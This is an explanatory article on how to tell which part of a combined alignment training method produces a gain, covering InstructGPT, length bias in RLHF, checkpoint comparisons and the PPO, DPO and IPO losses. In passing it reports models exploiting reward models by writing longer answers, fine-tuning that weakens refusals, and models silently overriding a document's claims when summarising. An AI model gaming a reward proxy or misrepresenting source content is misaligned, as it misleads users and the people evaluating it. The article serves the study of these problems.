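# Finding Which Part of a Combined Alignment Method Does the Work

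## What a combined method is, and what it means to credit one part of it

An alignment method is a procedure for making an AI system behave as its developers intend, for example by following instructions, telling the truth and declining to help with crimes. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, most of these methods involve extra training, and most change several things at once. The developers gather new data, choose people or software to judge answers, choose a training objective, order the stages and use more computation. Then they compare the finished model with the old one and report a single result.

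In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a guide for engineering students, Krishnamachari (2026) calls a combined method a bundle. An ingredient is one change within the bundle that the developers could have switched on or off by itself. Crediting an ingredient with the gain means making a claim about a model that has everything else in the bundle but lacks that ingredient. Usually nobody has trained that model. The bundle's overall score can't support the claim, so somebody has to train the other model or something close to it.

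### One ordinary pipeline, stage by stage

Training starts with a pretrained model, also called a base model. To make one, the developer adjusts a neural network until it predicts the next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or a piece of one) across an enormous store of text. The resulting model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, gives an example in his RLHF Book. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, moved on to the governor of Florida, and then gave calendar trivia about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

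The classic recipe for that further training comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022), which used it to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Contractors, about 40 of them in all, wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Then come preference labels. For about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the model, which gives between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. Those comparisons serve to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, $r$. Training pushes the numbers towards satisfying

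$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a wide gap means near certainty.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm named PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model is only an imperfect copy of the contractors' taste, so a model that maximises its score without limit ends up exploiting its errors. To hold this back, OpenAI maximised

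$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

which is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, minus a penalty that grows as the new model's probabilities drift away from those of the SFT model. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the final version OpenAI also mixed in some training on ordinary pretraining text.

The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people provide the labels. A language model can provide them instead, and its labels are called AI feedback. Lambert (2026) notes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that much preference labelling is now done this way. Some later methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train directly on the preference pairs.

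Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The table below lists the differences between the two models, with the less obvious changes in the last column.

| Stage | Announced change | Changes that come along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to imitate | Skill of whoever wrote them; choice of prompts; number of passes over the data |
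| Preference labels | Comparisons between answers | Strength and taste of the labeller; written instructions; which models supplied the answers |
| Reward model | A learned score | Size of the reward model; its errors, such as a bias towards long answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Optimisation against the score | More prompts; more computation; strength of the penalty; added pretraining text; longer answers |
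| Evaluation | A win rate | A judge who may share the labeller's taste; test prompts that may suit one model better |

Ouyang and colleagues did more than most to separate the stages. They compared plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, the SFT model and the reinforcement-learning models. The labellers' ratings rose at each step, except that adding pretraining text barely changed them. The added text did reduce the damage that RLHF had done on public language benchmarks, so whether an ingredient "works" depends on the measure. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public task collections in place of the demonstrations, using about a million examples from each. The resulting models did slightly worse than the SFT model, which was trained on demonstrations for 13,000 prompts, so the quantity of data alone can't explain the SFT gain.

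Even so, InstructGPT's training stages were not fully separate. OpenAI chose the final SFT model by its score on the reward model, so the "SFT only" condition had already benefited somewhat from the preference labels. The same group of contractors also supplied the training data and most of the grades, so InstructGPT might merely have learned that group's taste. OpenAI tested this with labellers who had produced no training data, and these labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

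Combined methods have grown since then. By Lambert's count, InstructGPT used about 10,000 instruction examples, and Tülu 3, two years later, used about a million. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compares nine recipes for training small reasoning models, published from January to October 2025, by which of nine techniques each one used. Nearly every recipe used several, and the combinations varied from team to team. *JustRL* concludes that it had become hard to tell which techniques mattered.

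### Taking a bundle apart

Suppose a woman has a dying houseplant. In one week she moves it to a bright window, starts giving it liquid fertiliser and puts it in a bigger pot. A month later the plant is thriving. Which change revived the plant?

The baseline is what she compares against, in this case the plant as it stood before that week. The choice of baseline matters. InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons against plain GPT-3 but only 71% against GPT-3 with a good prompt, so prompting closed part of the gap without any training.

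If she keeps the window and the pot but stops the fertiliser, she is running an ablation, which means removing or replacing one ingredient and leaving the rest alone. *Cross-Model Comparative Loss for Enhancing Neuronal Utility in Language Understanding* (2023) describes the word as an analogy to brain surgery. People who study the insides of trained networks also use it for silencing neurons while the network runs, which *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) presents as a test of whether a component is necessary for some behaviour. Ablating a training ingredient takes far more compute, because the developer has to train again without it. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent 16,000 GPU-hours on each ablation of their recipe. The compute required is probably one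 reason why so many combined methods are not ablated.

The opposite experiment is an add-one-in test, in which she goes back to the dark corner and the small pot and adds only fertiliser. She could also use a placebo ingredient, which has the form of the real one but not its supposed active content, such as water with green dye in it. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used a similar placebo in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Fine-tuning a chatbot on harmless material is known to weaken its refusals, and they tested whether the material or the process of fine-tuning was to blame. They had a small Llama model answer the training questions and then fine-tuned it on its own answers, which kept the process but removed the new content. The model was far less harmful than after training on outside answers, so most of the damage comes from the content or its format.

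One plant is weak evidence, though, because a cutting from the same parent might have died on the same windowsill. Training also involves chance, such as the random order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so repeating a run with different seeds shows how much the result varies by chance. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same model five times on the same data with the same settings and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that it fulfilled. In the worst case, the share was 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. A developer who removed one ingredient, trained once and saw harmfulness rise by five points would have learned very little, because changing the seed alone can shift the result by more than that.

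The problem persists in larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model trained to reason in Greek. The model's accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points across three seeds of one recipe, more than it did with any change of data or recipe, but the share of its reasoning written in Greek stayed the same. The amount of noise depends on the measure as well as the model, so it makes sense to check the variation across seeds before running ablations. Krishnamachari recommends at least ten runs per condition, which is a lot when each run takes 16,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues ran their full recipe three times and used the spread as their margin of error.

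The last term is interaction, which means that the effect of one ingredient depends on whether another is present. Fertiliser may do nothing for a plant in a dark corner but help the same plant a great deal in a window, so its effect has no single value.

### How credit goes astray

The fertiliser came dissolved in a litre of water, and the plant had needed water. The water was an unnoticed companion change, meaning that it was added along with the credited ingredient and produced the effect.

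*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examined a popular recipe in which developers first fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained it further on preference labels from GPT-4. The second stage often raised the win rate by more than ten points, and the gain was credited to learning from feedback. But the second stage also introduced a stronger model, GPT-4. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 write the example answers instead, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone matched or beat the two-stage recipe on every base model they tried. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) cites earlier cases of the same mistake, in which researchers credited new network architectures with a series of improvements that came from better tuning of the training settings.

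Redundancy misleads in the other direction, because it can make a useful part look useless. If two flatmates each water the plant, neither knowing about the other, either one can stop without harming it, so ablating each in turn would suggest that watering is useless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input $X$, either 0 or 1, feeds two copies $A$ and $B$, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Deleting either copy alone leaves the output equal to $X$, but deleting both leaves it stuck at 0. On this evidence, a report should say that either path suffices, since picking one as the cause would be arbitrary.

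That example concerns parts of a network. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) reports that redundancy is very common there, so ablating one part at a time probably misses many real causes. The paper also describes an asymmetric case in which one cause is active and a backup is inactive. Ablation finds the active cause, but it reveals the backup only once the active cause has been removed. The same logic applies to training stages. If two stages each teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, each would look dispensable when removed on its own.

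An ingredient's effect can also depend on the rest of the method. He and colleagues took a penalty on overlong answers from DAPO, a reinforcement-learning recipe where it helps, and added it to their own simpler recipe. The score on a set of competition maths problems levelled off at 50% instead of 55%, and the variety of the model's outputs collapsed. Something else in DAPO presumably makes the penalty useful, but they did not identify what. When they also added a more forgiving answer-checker, the score fell to 45%. Since they never tried the checker without the penalty, this further drop might come from the checker alone or from the combination.

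### Needed here, or useful on its own?

Much of this confusion comes from running two questions together. Write $y(\cdot)$ for the score of a model trained with the ingredients in the brackets, and take a bundle of two, $A$ and $B$. "Is $A$ needed here?" asks for $y(A,B) - y(B)$, which an ablation measures. "Would $A$ help on its own?" asks for $y(A) - y(\text{none})$, which takes an add-one-in test. The gap between the two answers is the interaction:

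$$y(A,B) - y(A) - y(B) + y(\text{none})$$

If the effects of the two ingredients add up, the interaction between them is zero and either experiment is enough. The interaction is negative when the ingredients duplicate each other and positive when each needs the other. Measuring it requires all four models (with neither ingredient, each one alone, and both), which is the simplest case of a factorial design.

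Khatri and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment on a precision fix and got results that seemed to conflict. The fix computes the network's final layer with 32-bit numbers, so that the copy of the model that writes answers and the copy that learns from them compute the same probabilities. Adding it to a baseline recipe for an 8-billion-parameter model raised the estimated ceiling on performance from 0.52 to 0.61, with a margin of error of 0.02. Removing it from the full recipe, which contained seven other choices, made little difference. Similarly, adding a newer loss function (the formula that training minimises) early on raised the ceiling considerably, but removing it at the end only reduced efficiency somewhat.

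Both sets of measurements can be right. Plausibly, the fix and the newer loss guard against the same numerical problem, so either one is enough. Removing both from the full recipe together would test this. Khatri and colleagues kept the fix because removing it did hurt a larger model of a different design. The ablation is useful to someone who wants to simplify the 8-billion-parameter recipe, but someone who wants to use the fix in a different recipe needs the other result, because the ablation doesn't show that the fix is unhelpful there. Krishnamachari similarly warns that a clean ablation on one benchmark doesn't show that the components are independent, or that the ingredient would help anywhere else.

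### Four verdicts

Crediting the wrong part of a method mostly wastes computation in competition maths, but in alignment, a developer who misjudges what makes a model safe may drop the part that matters or rely on a part that does nothing, and may not notice either mistake before users do. Developers already lose the part that matters by accident through fine-tuning that looks harmless. Such fine-tuning made models more harmful in every pairing of model and dataset that Fraser and colleagues tested, and they suspect that most well-meaning developers don't know they are releasing a less safe model.

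There are four possible verdicts on a claim that an ingredient produced a gain. Each verdict applies to one claim rather than to the whole method, so a method with several claims may have several different verdicts.

- Confirmed: the credited ingredient held up. Removing it, or putting a placebo in its place, shrinks the gain by more than a change of seed would, while the data, the labeller and the computation stay level. A repeat by another team or on another model adds a lot.
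- Narrowed: the effect is real, but only under conditions that someone can state. The precision fix belongs here, since its value depends on the loss function and the model.
- Reassigned: another factor explains most of the gain. This takes positive evidence. The other factor should reproduce most of the gain without the credited ingredient, and the credited ingredient should add little once both sides of the comparison have that factor. A failed ablation isn't enough, because a redundant ingredient fails ablations too.
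- Contested: careful studies disagree, and nobody has found the difference in set-up that would reconcile them.

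## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the length of answers

InstructGPT's best-known result is that labellers preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues credited fine-tuning with human feedback, which covers both the example answers and the preference labels. The largest InstructGPT also won 73.4% of comparisons against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which was fine-tuned only on the example answers. The reinforcement-learning stage therefore added a good deal, though it took about twelve times as much computation as SFT.

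A win rate doesn't show why labellers preferred the answers. Models tend to write more after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and people often judge longer answers to be better. If length explains most of the win rate, the model learned much less from the preference labels than the win rate suggests.

### What each stage did to InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues also ran automatic tests on each version of the model. The last two columns of the table show the model after reinforcement learning, first without the added pretraining text and then with it.

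| Test (175-billion-parameter models) | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers both true and informative (TruthfulQA) | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |
| Toxicity when asked to be respectful (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

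The stage responsible for the change differs between measures. Truthfulness barely moved with SFT and jumped with PPO, while toxicity fell with SFT and then stayed about level. Reading comprehension and translation dropped sharply with PPO and mostly recovered when the pretraining text was added.

The text mixed into training seems to have preserved those skills. OpenAI also tried a stronger penalty on drifting away from the SFT model, but in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a penalty 100 times the default didn't repair the losses. Mixing in the text doubled the training time, but the extra computation doesn't explain the recovery, because longer training made the benchmark scores worse. In the smallest model, however, adding the text lowered the share of true and informative answers from 52% with PPO alone to 29%.

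The win rates compare the models' answers without controlling for length. The paper mentions length once. On a toxicity test, the SFT model's answers were the least toxic and the least liked, and Ouyang and colleagues suggested that they might be very short or degenerate.

### Splitting the gain by length

Earlier researchers had noticed that PPO lengthens answers but had mostly dismissed it as a side effect. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement it accounts for. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three public datasets:

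- WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons between long answers to general questions.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum StackExchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chat replies that a language model wrote. The worse reply comes from a prompt with an added instruction, for example to be unhelpful.

PPO raised the average length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The reward model's scores rose as well. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each group:

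$$\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\right)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers from both models in group $b$, and $N$ is the total across all groups. Anything this sum doesn't account for comes from answers moving into groups of longer answers.

Suppose each model writes 100 answers and there are only two groups (the numbers are invented).

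| | SFT answers | Their average reward | PPO answers | Their average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 0.0 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Long | 20 | 1.0 | 80 | 1.1 |
| All | 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.9 |

The average reward rises by 0.7 after PPO. Short answers score only 0.1 more than short answers did before, and long answers also gain 0.1. The other 0.6 comes from 60 in every 100 answers moving from the short group to the long one. Only 0.1 of the 0.7 gain, or 14%, is therefore not due to length.

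In the real data, that share was 2.0% on WebGPT, 27.2% on RLCD and 53.4% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because few answers after PPO were as short as the SFT model's, leaving little to compare within groups. Singhal and colleagues repeated the run with a drift penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together, and got 15.1%, which is still small. On Stack, the SFT model's answers were already near the length limit, so PPO could gain less by lengthening them.

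Splitting finished answers by length cannot isolate the effect of length, however the groups are chosen, because the questions that draw long answers may differ from the others in ways that also affect the reward. Measuring that effect requires controlling length directly.

### Length as the only reward

Singhal and colleagues did this by replacing the reward model with a formula that only counts tokens:

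$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer's length equals a target $L$, which the researchers set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The formula serves as a placebo because it contains nothing about what people prefer. The researchers compared the resulting models with the SFT model on 500 held-out questions per setting, using a panel of simulated raters built from OpenAI's models. As a further check, they had the SFT model write eight answers to each question and kept the longest.

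| Win rate against SFT (average length in tokens) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length-only reward, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The token counter did as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. With 500 questions, a win rate near 58% has a standard error of about two points, so the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance.

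On WebGPT and RLCD, a preference for long answers can't fully explain the gain from length-only PPO. The longest of eight SFT answers did no better than an ordinary one, although it was longer than the answers from length-only PPO. Removing the drift penalty from length-only PPO made its answers even longer but eliminated most of the gain. The length target and the penalty therefore interact, since the target needed the penalty to work. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevents the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it has to reach the target by writing more descriptively. If so, asking for length is a crude way of asking for content. On Stack, however, picking the longest answer worked about as well as any other method.

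Singhal and colleagues point out that the raters are language models and may have their own length bias. Their significance tests also resample questions rather than training runs, so the tests don't account for variation between seeds.

### Tracing the bias to the reward model

PPO might lengthen answers because of the algorithm or because of the scores it maximises. Singhal and colleagues first tested four changes to the algorithm: strengthening the drift penalty, rescaling the rewards, subtracting points for length, and discarding long answers during training. The last two often made training fail. Where training succeeded, answers were still longer than the SFT model's, and the reward was always lower than with standard PPO. On WebGPT, however, rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the new model still won 49% of comparisons against standard PPO, so the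 extra length brought almost no advantage.

Among eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and reward model score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The preference data leans only mildly towards longer answers. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the labels 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. On WebGPT, the trained reward model agreed with the labels just 61.5% of the time, about six points better than the rule.

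Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs that confidence stayed near zero, meaning the model never really learned to tell the two answers apart. It became confident mostly on pairs where the longer answer had won, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually favoured the longer answer. A small set of easy examples seems to have taught the model to score answers by length, turning a mild preference for longer answers in the data into a strong one.

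Changing the preference data had the largest effect. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until, at every difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On Stack, PPO with a reward model trained on the balanced data wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's 203, and won 57% of comparisons against standard PPO. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length stayed at 0.62, and the win rate against standard PPO was 44%.

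DPO also lengthened answers in all three settings, so the choice of algorithm doesn't seem to be the cause. The training goal matters more. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness, PPO no longer lengthened the answers. The model's scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, probably because refusals are short and usually harmless.

These results come from small models and public data. OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT predicted the choices of labellers whose data it wasn't trained on 69.6% of the time, close to the rate of about 73% at which OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other. That suggests it was a better reward model than the WebGPT one, so the 2% figure shouldn't be applied to InstructGPT.

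### Longer, or better?

An answer may be longer because it contains more, in which case length is part of the benefit. Singhal and colleagues print sample answers of this kind, and others that are longer without being better. When asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate, the model chose paper and plastic cups before PPO. After PPO, it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails and added a long explanation. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the model gave one sentence about muscle memory before PPO. After PPO, it gave a rambling paragraph that concluded that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

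Before InstructGPT, OpenAI researchers had already controlled for length in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They fitted a logistic regression that predicts which of two summaries a person will prefer from the models that wrote them and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives an estimate of the preference at equal length. On Reddit posts, the model trained on human feedback beat the supervised one at every length they examined. This result, which is based on human ratings, is probably the best evidence that preference training teaches something besides length.

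*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares AI labels with human ones, uses a similar correction. Summaries averaged 132 characters after SFT, 161 after training on human labels and 164 after training on AI labels, so the two kinds of feedback lengthened them about equally. The researchers call their correction imperfect because it assumes that the regression accurately estimates how length affects people's judgments.

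The raw win rate measures which model people would choose, while the corrected one, even with an accurate regression, measures which they would choose if both models wrote the same amount. If a model learns to include the oven temperature in its recipes, its answers get longer and more useful, and a correction for length may remove part of that gain from its score. If raters also prefer longer answers regardless of content, the raw figure probably overstates the improvement and the corrected one understates it, so it makes sense to report both.

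Another option is to deal with length when collecting the labels. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), labellers judged how well each summary used its space, as if a 100-token summary had a budget of 100 tokens. With that instruction, length had no significant effect on the ratings. So at least some of the preference for long answers depends on what labellers are asked.

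Singhal and colleagues' evidence supports part of the objection. The shorter and better answers on Stack show that a model can improve without writing longer answers, and the rescaled run on WebGPT shows that much of the extra text had no value to the raters. The RLCD results are harder to interpret. Every method that shortened the answers there lowered the win rate, but so did two methods that left them at least as long, so length isn't clearly the cause.

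### Rewards that nobody thought to check

Singhal and colleagues could test length because they already suspected it. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes Obj-Disco, a method that works without a prior guess. It uses checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training) and builds up a short list of plain-language goals that together predict the reward.

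Each round begins with the prompts on which the current list predicts the reward worst. A language model reads the answers that successive checkpoints gave to those prompts and proposes descriptions of what changed. The method selects the description that most reduces the prediction error, then checks that several other models can score answers consistently from the description alone and that the scores follow a smooth trend over training.

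Chen and colleagues report that the resulting lists capture more than 90% of the behaviour of popular open reward models. For summaries, the list included conciseness, so not every reward model favours length. In a case study on safety training, the method also found a growing willingness to discuss illegal acts, which other methods rarely detected. A list that predicts the reward well can still include a feature that only correlates with the real cause. For example, it might include length when the reward model is responding to detail. The method is best at suggesting possible causes, which an ablation or a placebo can then test.

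### Comparing released checkpoints stage by stage

Some developers now publish a copy of the model after each stage of training, so outsiders can find the stage at which a behaviour appeared. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this for silent overriding in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. For example, a model asked to summarise a document claiming that the Sun orbits the Earth might write that the Earth orbits the Sun, without mentioning the change.

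The study used 940 pairs of documents written to be identical except for the central claim, which the model should agree with in one version and reject in the other. The gap is the share of faithful outputs on the version the model should agree with minus the share on the version it should reject, in percentage points. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 are open model families trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on answers that software can check.

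| Model and task | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, summary | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B, summary | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B, summary | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B, summary | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, reasoning before the summary | 19.1 | 21.6 | 22.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, answering a question about the document | 26.3 | 23.2 | 21.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B, judging whether the document supports a claim | 28.2 | 31.4 | 30.0 |

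In Zahraei and colleagues' figures, the gap fell at the last stage in two of the four models and rose by at most 0.3 points in the others. This contradicts their statement in the introduction that the gap grows at every stage. The increase at DPO is large in all four models, as long as the task is a plain summary.

In the bottom three rows, though, where Tülu 3 8B reasons first, answers a question or judges support, most or all of the gap is already there after SFT. Someone who had tested only question answering on this model would have attributed the gap to SFT and not to DPO. In the larger Tülu model, the gap on question answering rises from 13.0 to 35.1 at DPO, so the result depends on the model as well as the task. The comparison also starts at SFT rather than at a base model, so it doesn't measure how much of the gap in the first column SFT itself produced.

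Each training stage combines several components, so finding the stage responsible for an effect doesn't show which component is responsible. Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models on Tülu 3's data, with and without the examples that a classifier had marked as related to safety. They repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training equal. On documents about safety topics, removing the safety data shrank the gap after DPO from 40.4 points to 32.9. They call safety training a primary driver of the problem in this area, but more than four-fifths of the gap remained without the safety data.

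Changing the preference pairs had a larger effect. Zahraei and colleagues reran only the DPO stage, using pairs in which the faithful summary was preferred, and the overall gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7. This suggests that the gap came more from the content of the pairs than from the DPO algorithm. However, the new run used only 1,119 pairs, so the amount of training probably changed too. They also didn't measure the effect on the model's safety or other abilities.

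### Verdicts

- Mixing pretraining text into PPO protects InstructGPT's performance on public benchmarks: **confirmed**. A stronger drift penalty couldn't replace it, and longer training made the scores worse.
- Reinforcement learning on human preferences produces answers that people like better than those from SFT: **narrowed**. For summaries of Reddit posts this holds at equal length. InstructGPT's 73.4% includes whatever length contributed.
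- On WebGPT and RLCD, the gain came from what the reward model had learned about preferences: **reassigned**, to a length target combined with a drift penalty, as far as simulated raters can tell.
- On Stack, the reward model improved answers by more than lengthening them: **narrowed**. A length-only reward matched the standard reward model, and the one trained on length-balanced data beat it with shorter answers.
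- The DPO stage introduced silent overriding in Tülu 3 and OLMo 3: **narrowed**, to plain summaries. On other tasks, Tülu 3 8B already had most of the gap after SFT.

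## Preference-learning algorithms and their loss functions

A developer with preference labels still has to choose an algorithm for improving the model with them. PPO and DPO are the best known, and researchers have proposed dozens of others since DPO appeared in 2023. Most of these change the loss function, and the papers introducing them tend to report an improvement over DPO. But a new loss usually comes with its own code, settings and data, any of which could have caused the improvement, and a similar problem had already occurred with PPO.

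### The small print in PPO's code

PPO dates from 2017, when researchers tested such algorithms mostly on simulated robots learning to walk. Its developers meant it as a refinement of an older algorithm, TRPO (trust region policy optimization). Both train a policy, the network that picks the robot's actions, on actions the policy has just taken. That experience says little about how a very different policy would do, so both algorithms try to keep each update small. TRPO puts a limit on the average distance between the old and new action probabilities, which is expensive to compute. PPO has a cheaper rule, called clipping. It maximises the average of

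$$\min\left(\rho \hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and $\hat A$ estimates how much better than expected the action turned out. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a good action earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%.

Researchers widely credited clipping with PPO's advantage over TRPO. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, read the standard PPO code and found nine other changes that the TRPO baselines lacked. The code rescales and clips rewards, normalises and clips observations, and limits how far predictions of future reward can move in one update. It also starts the networks from special initial weights, lowers the learning rate over time, caps the size of the gradient and uses tanh activations.

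Engstrom and colleagues were able to test all 16 on-off combinations of four of these: the limit on predictions, the rescaled rewards, the initial weights and the falling learning rate. For each combination, they trained agents with five seeds and chose the best learning rate. All but the limit on predictions made a significant difference. They then tested each of the two algorithms with and without the code details, training at least 80 agents for each estimate.

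| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no details | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO, no details | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with details | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| PPO with details | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |

Without the details, PPO scores slightly lower than TRPO on Walker2d and slightly higher on Hopper and Humanoid. With them, TRPO nearly matches PPO on Hopper and scores much higher on Humanoid. On Walker2d, how much each change contributes depends on which is made first. Adding the details to TRPO gains 259 points, and switching to PPO then gains another 242. In the other order, switching to PPO loses 56 points and adding the details then gains 557. The details raise the effect of switching to PPO by 298 points on Walker2d and lower it by 312 on Humanoid, so no single number describes the effect of PPO's update rule.

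The implementation details had a larger maximum effect than the choice of algorithm on all three robots. But Engstrom and colleagues go too far when they write that the choice of algorithm has no significant effect once the details are the same. When PPO and TRPO both include the details, their confidence intervals don't overlap on Walker2d or Humanoid.

Removing clipping, and searching for the best code details to use without it, left the Humanoid score about the same (831 without clipping, 806 with it) but lowered the score by 142 points on Hopper and 425 on Walker2d. So clipping probably helps somewhat, though less than its reputation suggests. Each update begins with $\rho = 1$, where clipping has no effect, and if a step carries $\rho$ past the limit, the clipped formula stops pushing it further but doesn't pull it back. In the experiments, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit.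 The code details changed how far the policy moved during training, which clipping was supposed to control.

### From a reward model to a single formula

DPO starts from the objective that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a reward minus a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. If a model could represent any set of probabilities at all, the best one under that objective would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

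Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The formula for preferences depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains no separate reward, and a developer can train the language model directly on the labelled pairs by minimising

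$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, and $y_l$ is the rejected one. Each logarithm measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The bracket is the preferred answer's change minus the rejected answer's. The constant $\beta$ sets how large that difference must be before the loss is small.

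At the start of training, the model matches the reference model, so the bracket is zero and the implied chance that the preferred answer wins is 50%. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising that chance to 90% requires the odds between the two answers to shift by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes per token are enough. If both answers have 100 tokens, each preferred token needs to become about 12% more likely and each rejected token about 10% less likely. Longer answers spread the change over more tokens, so length affects the DPO loss even though it does not appear in the formula.

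IPO (identity preference optimization) keeps the bracket and replaces the outer function:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, even on a pair the model already gets right. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$, and rises if the gap goes past it. This is meant to reduce overfitting to the labels.

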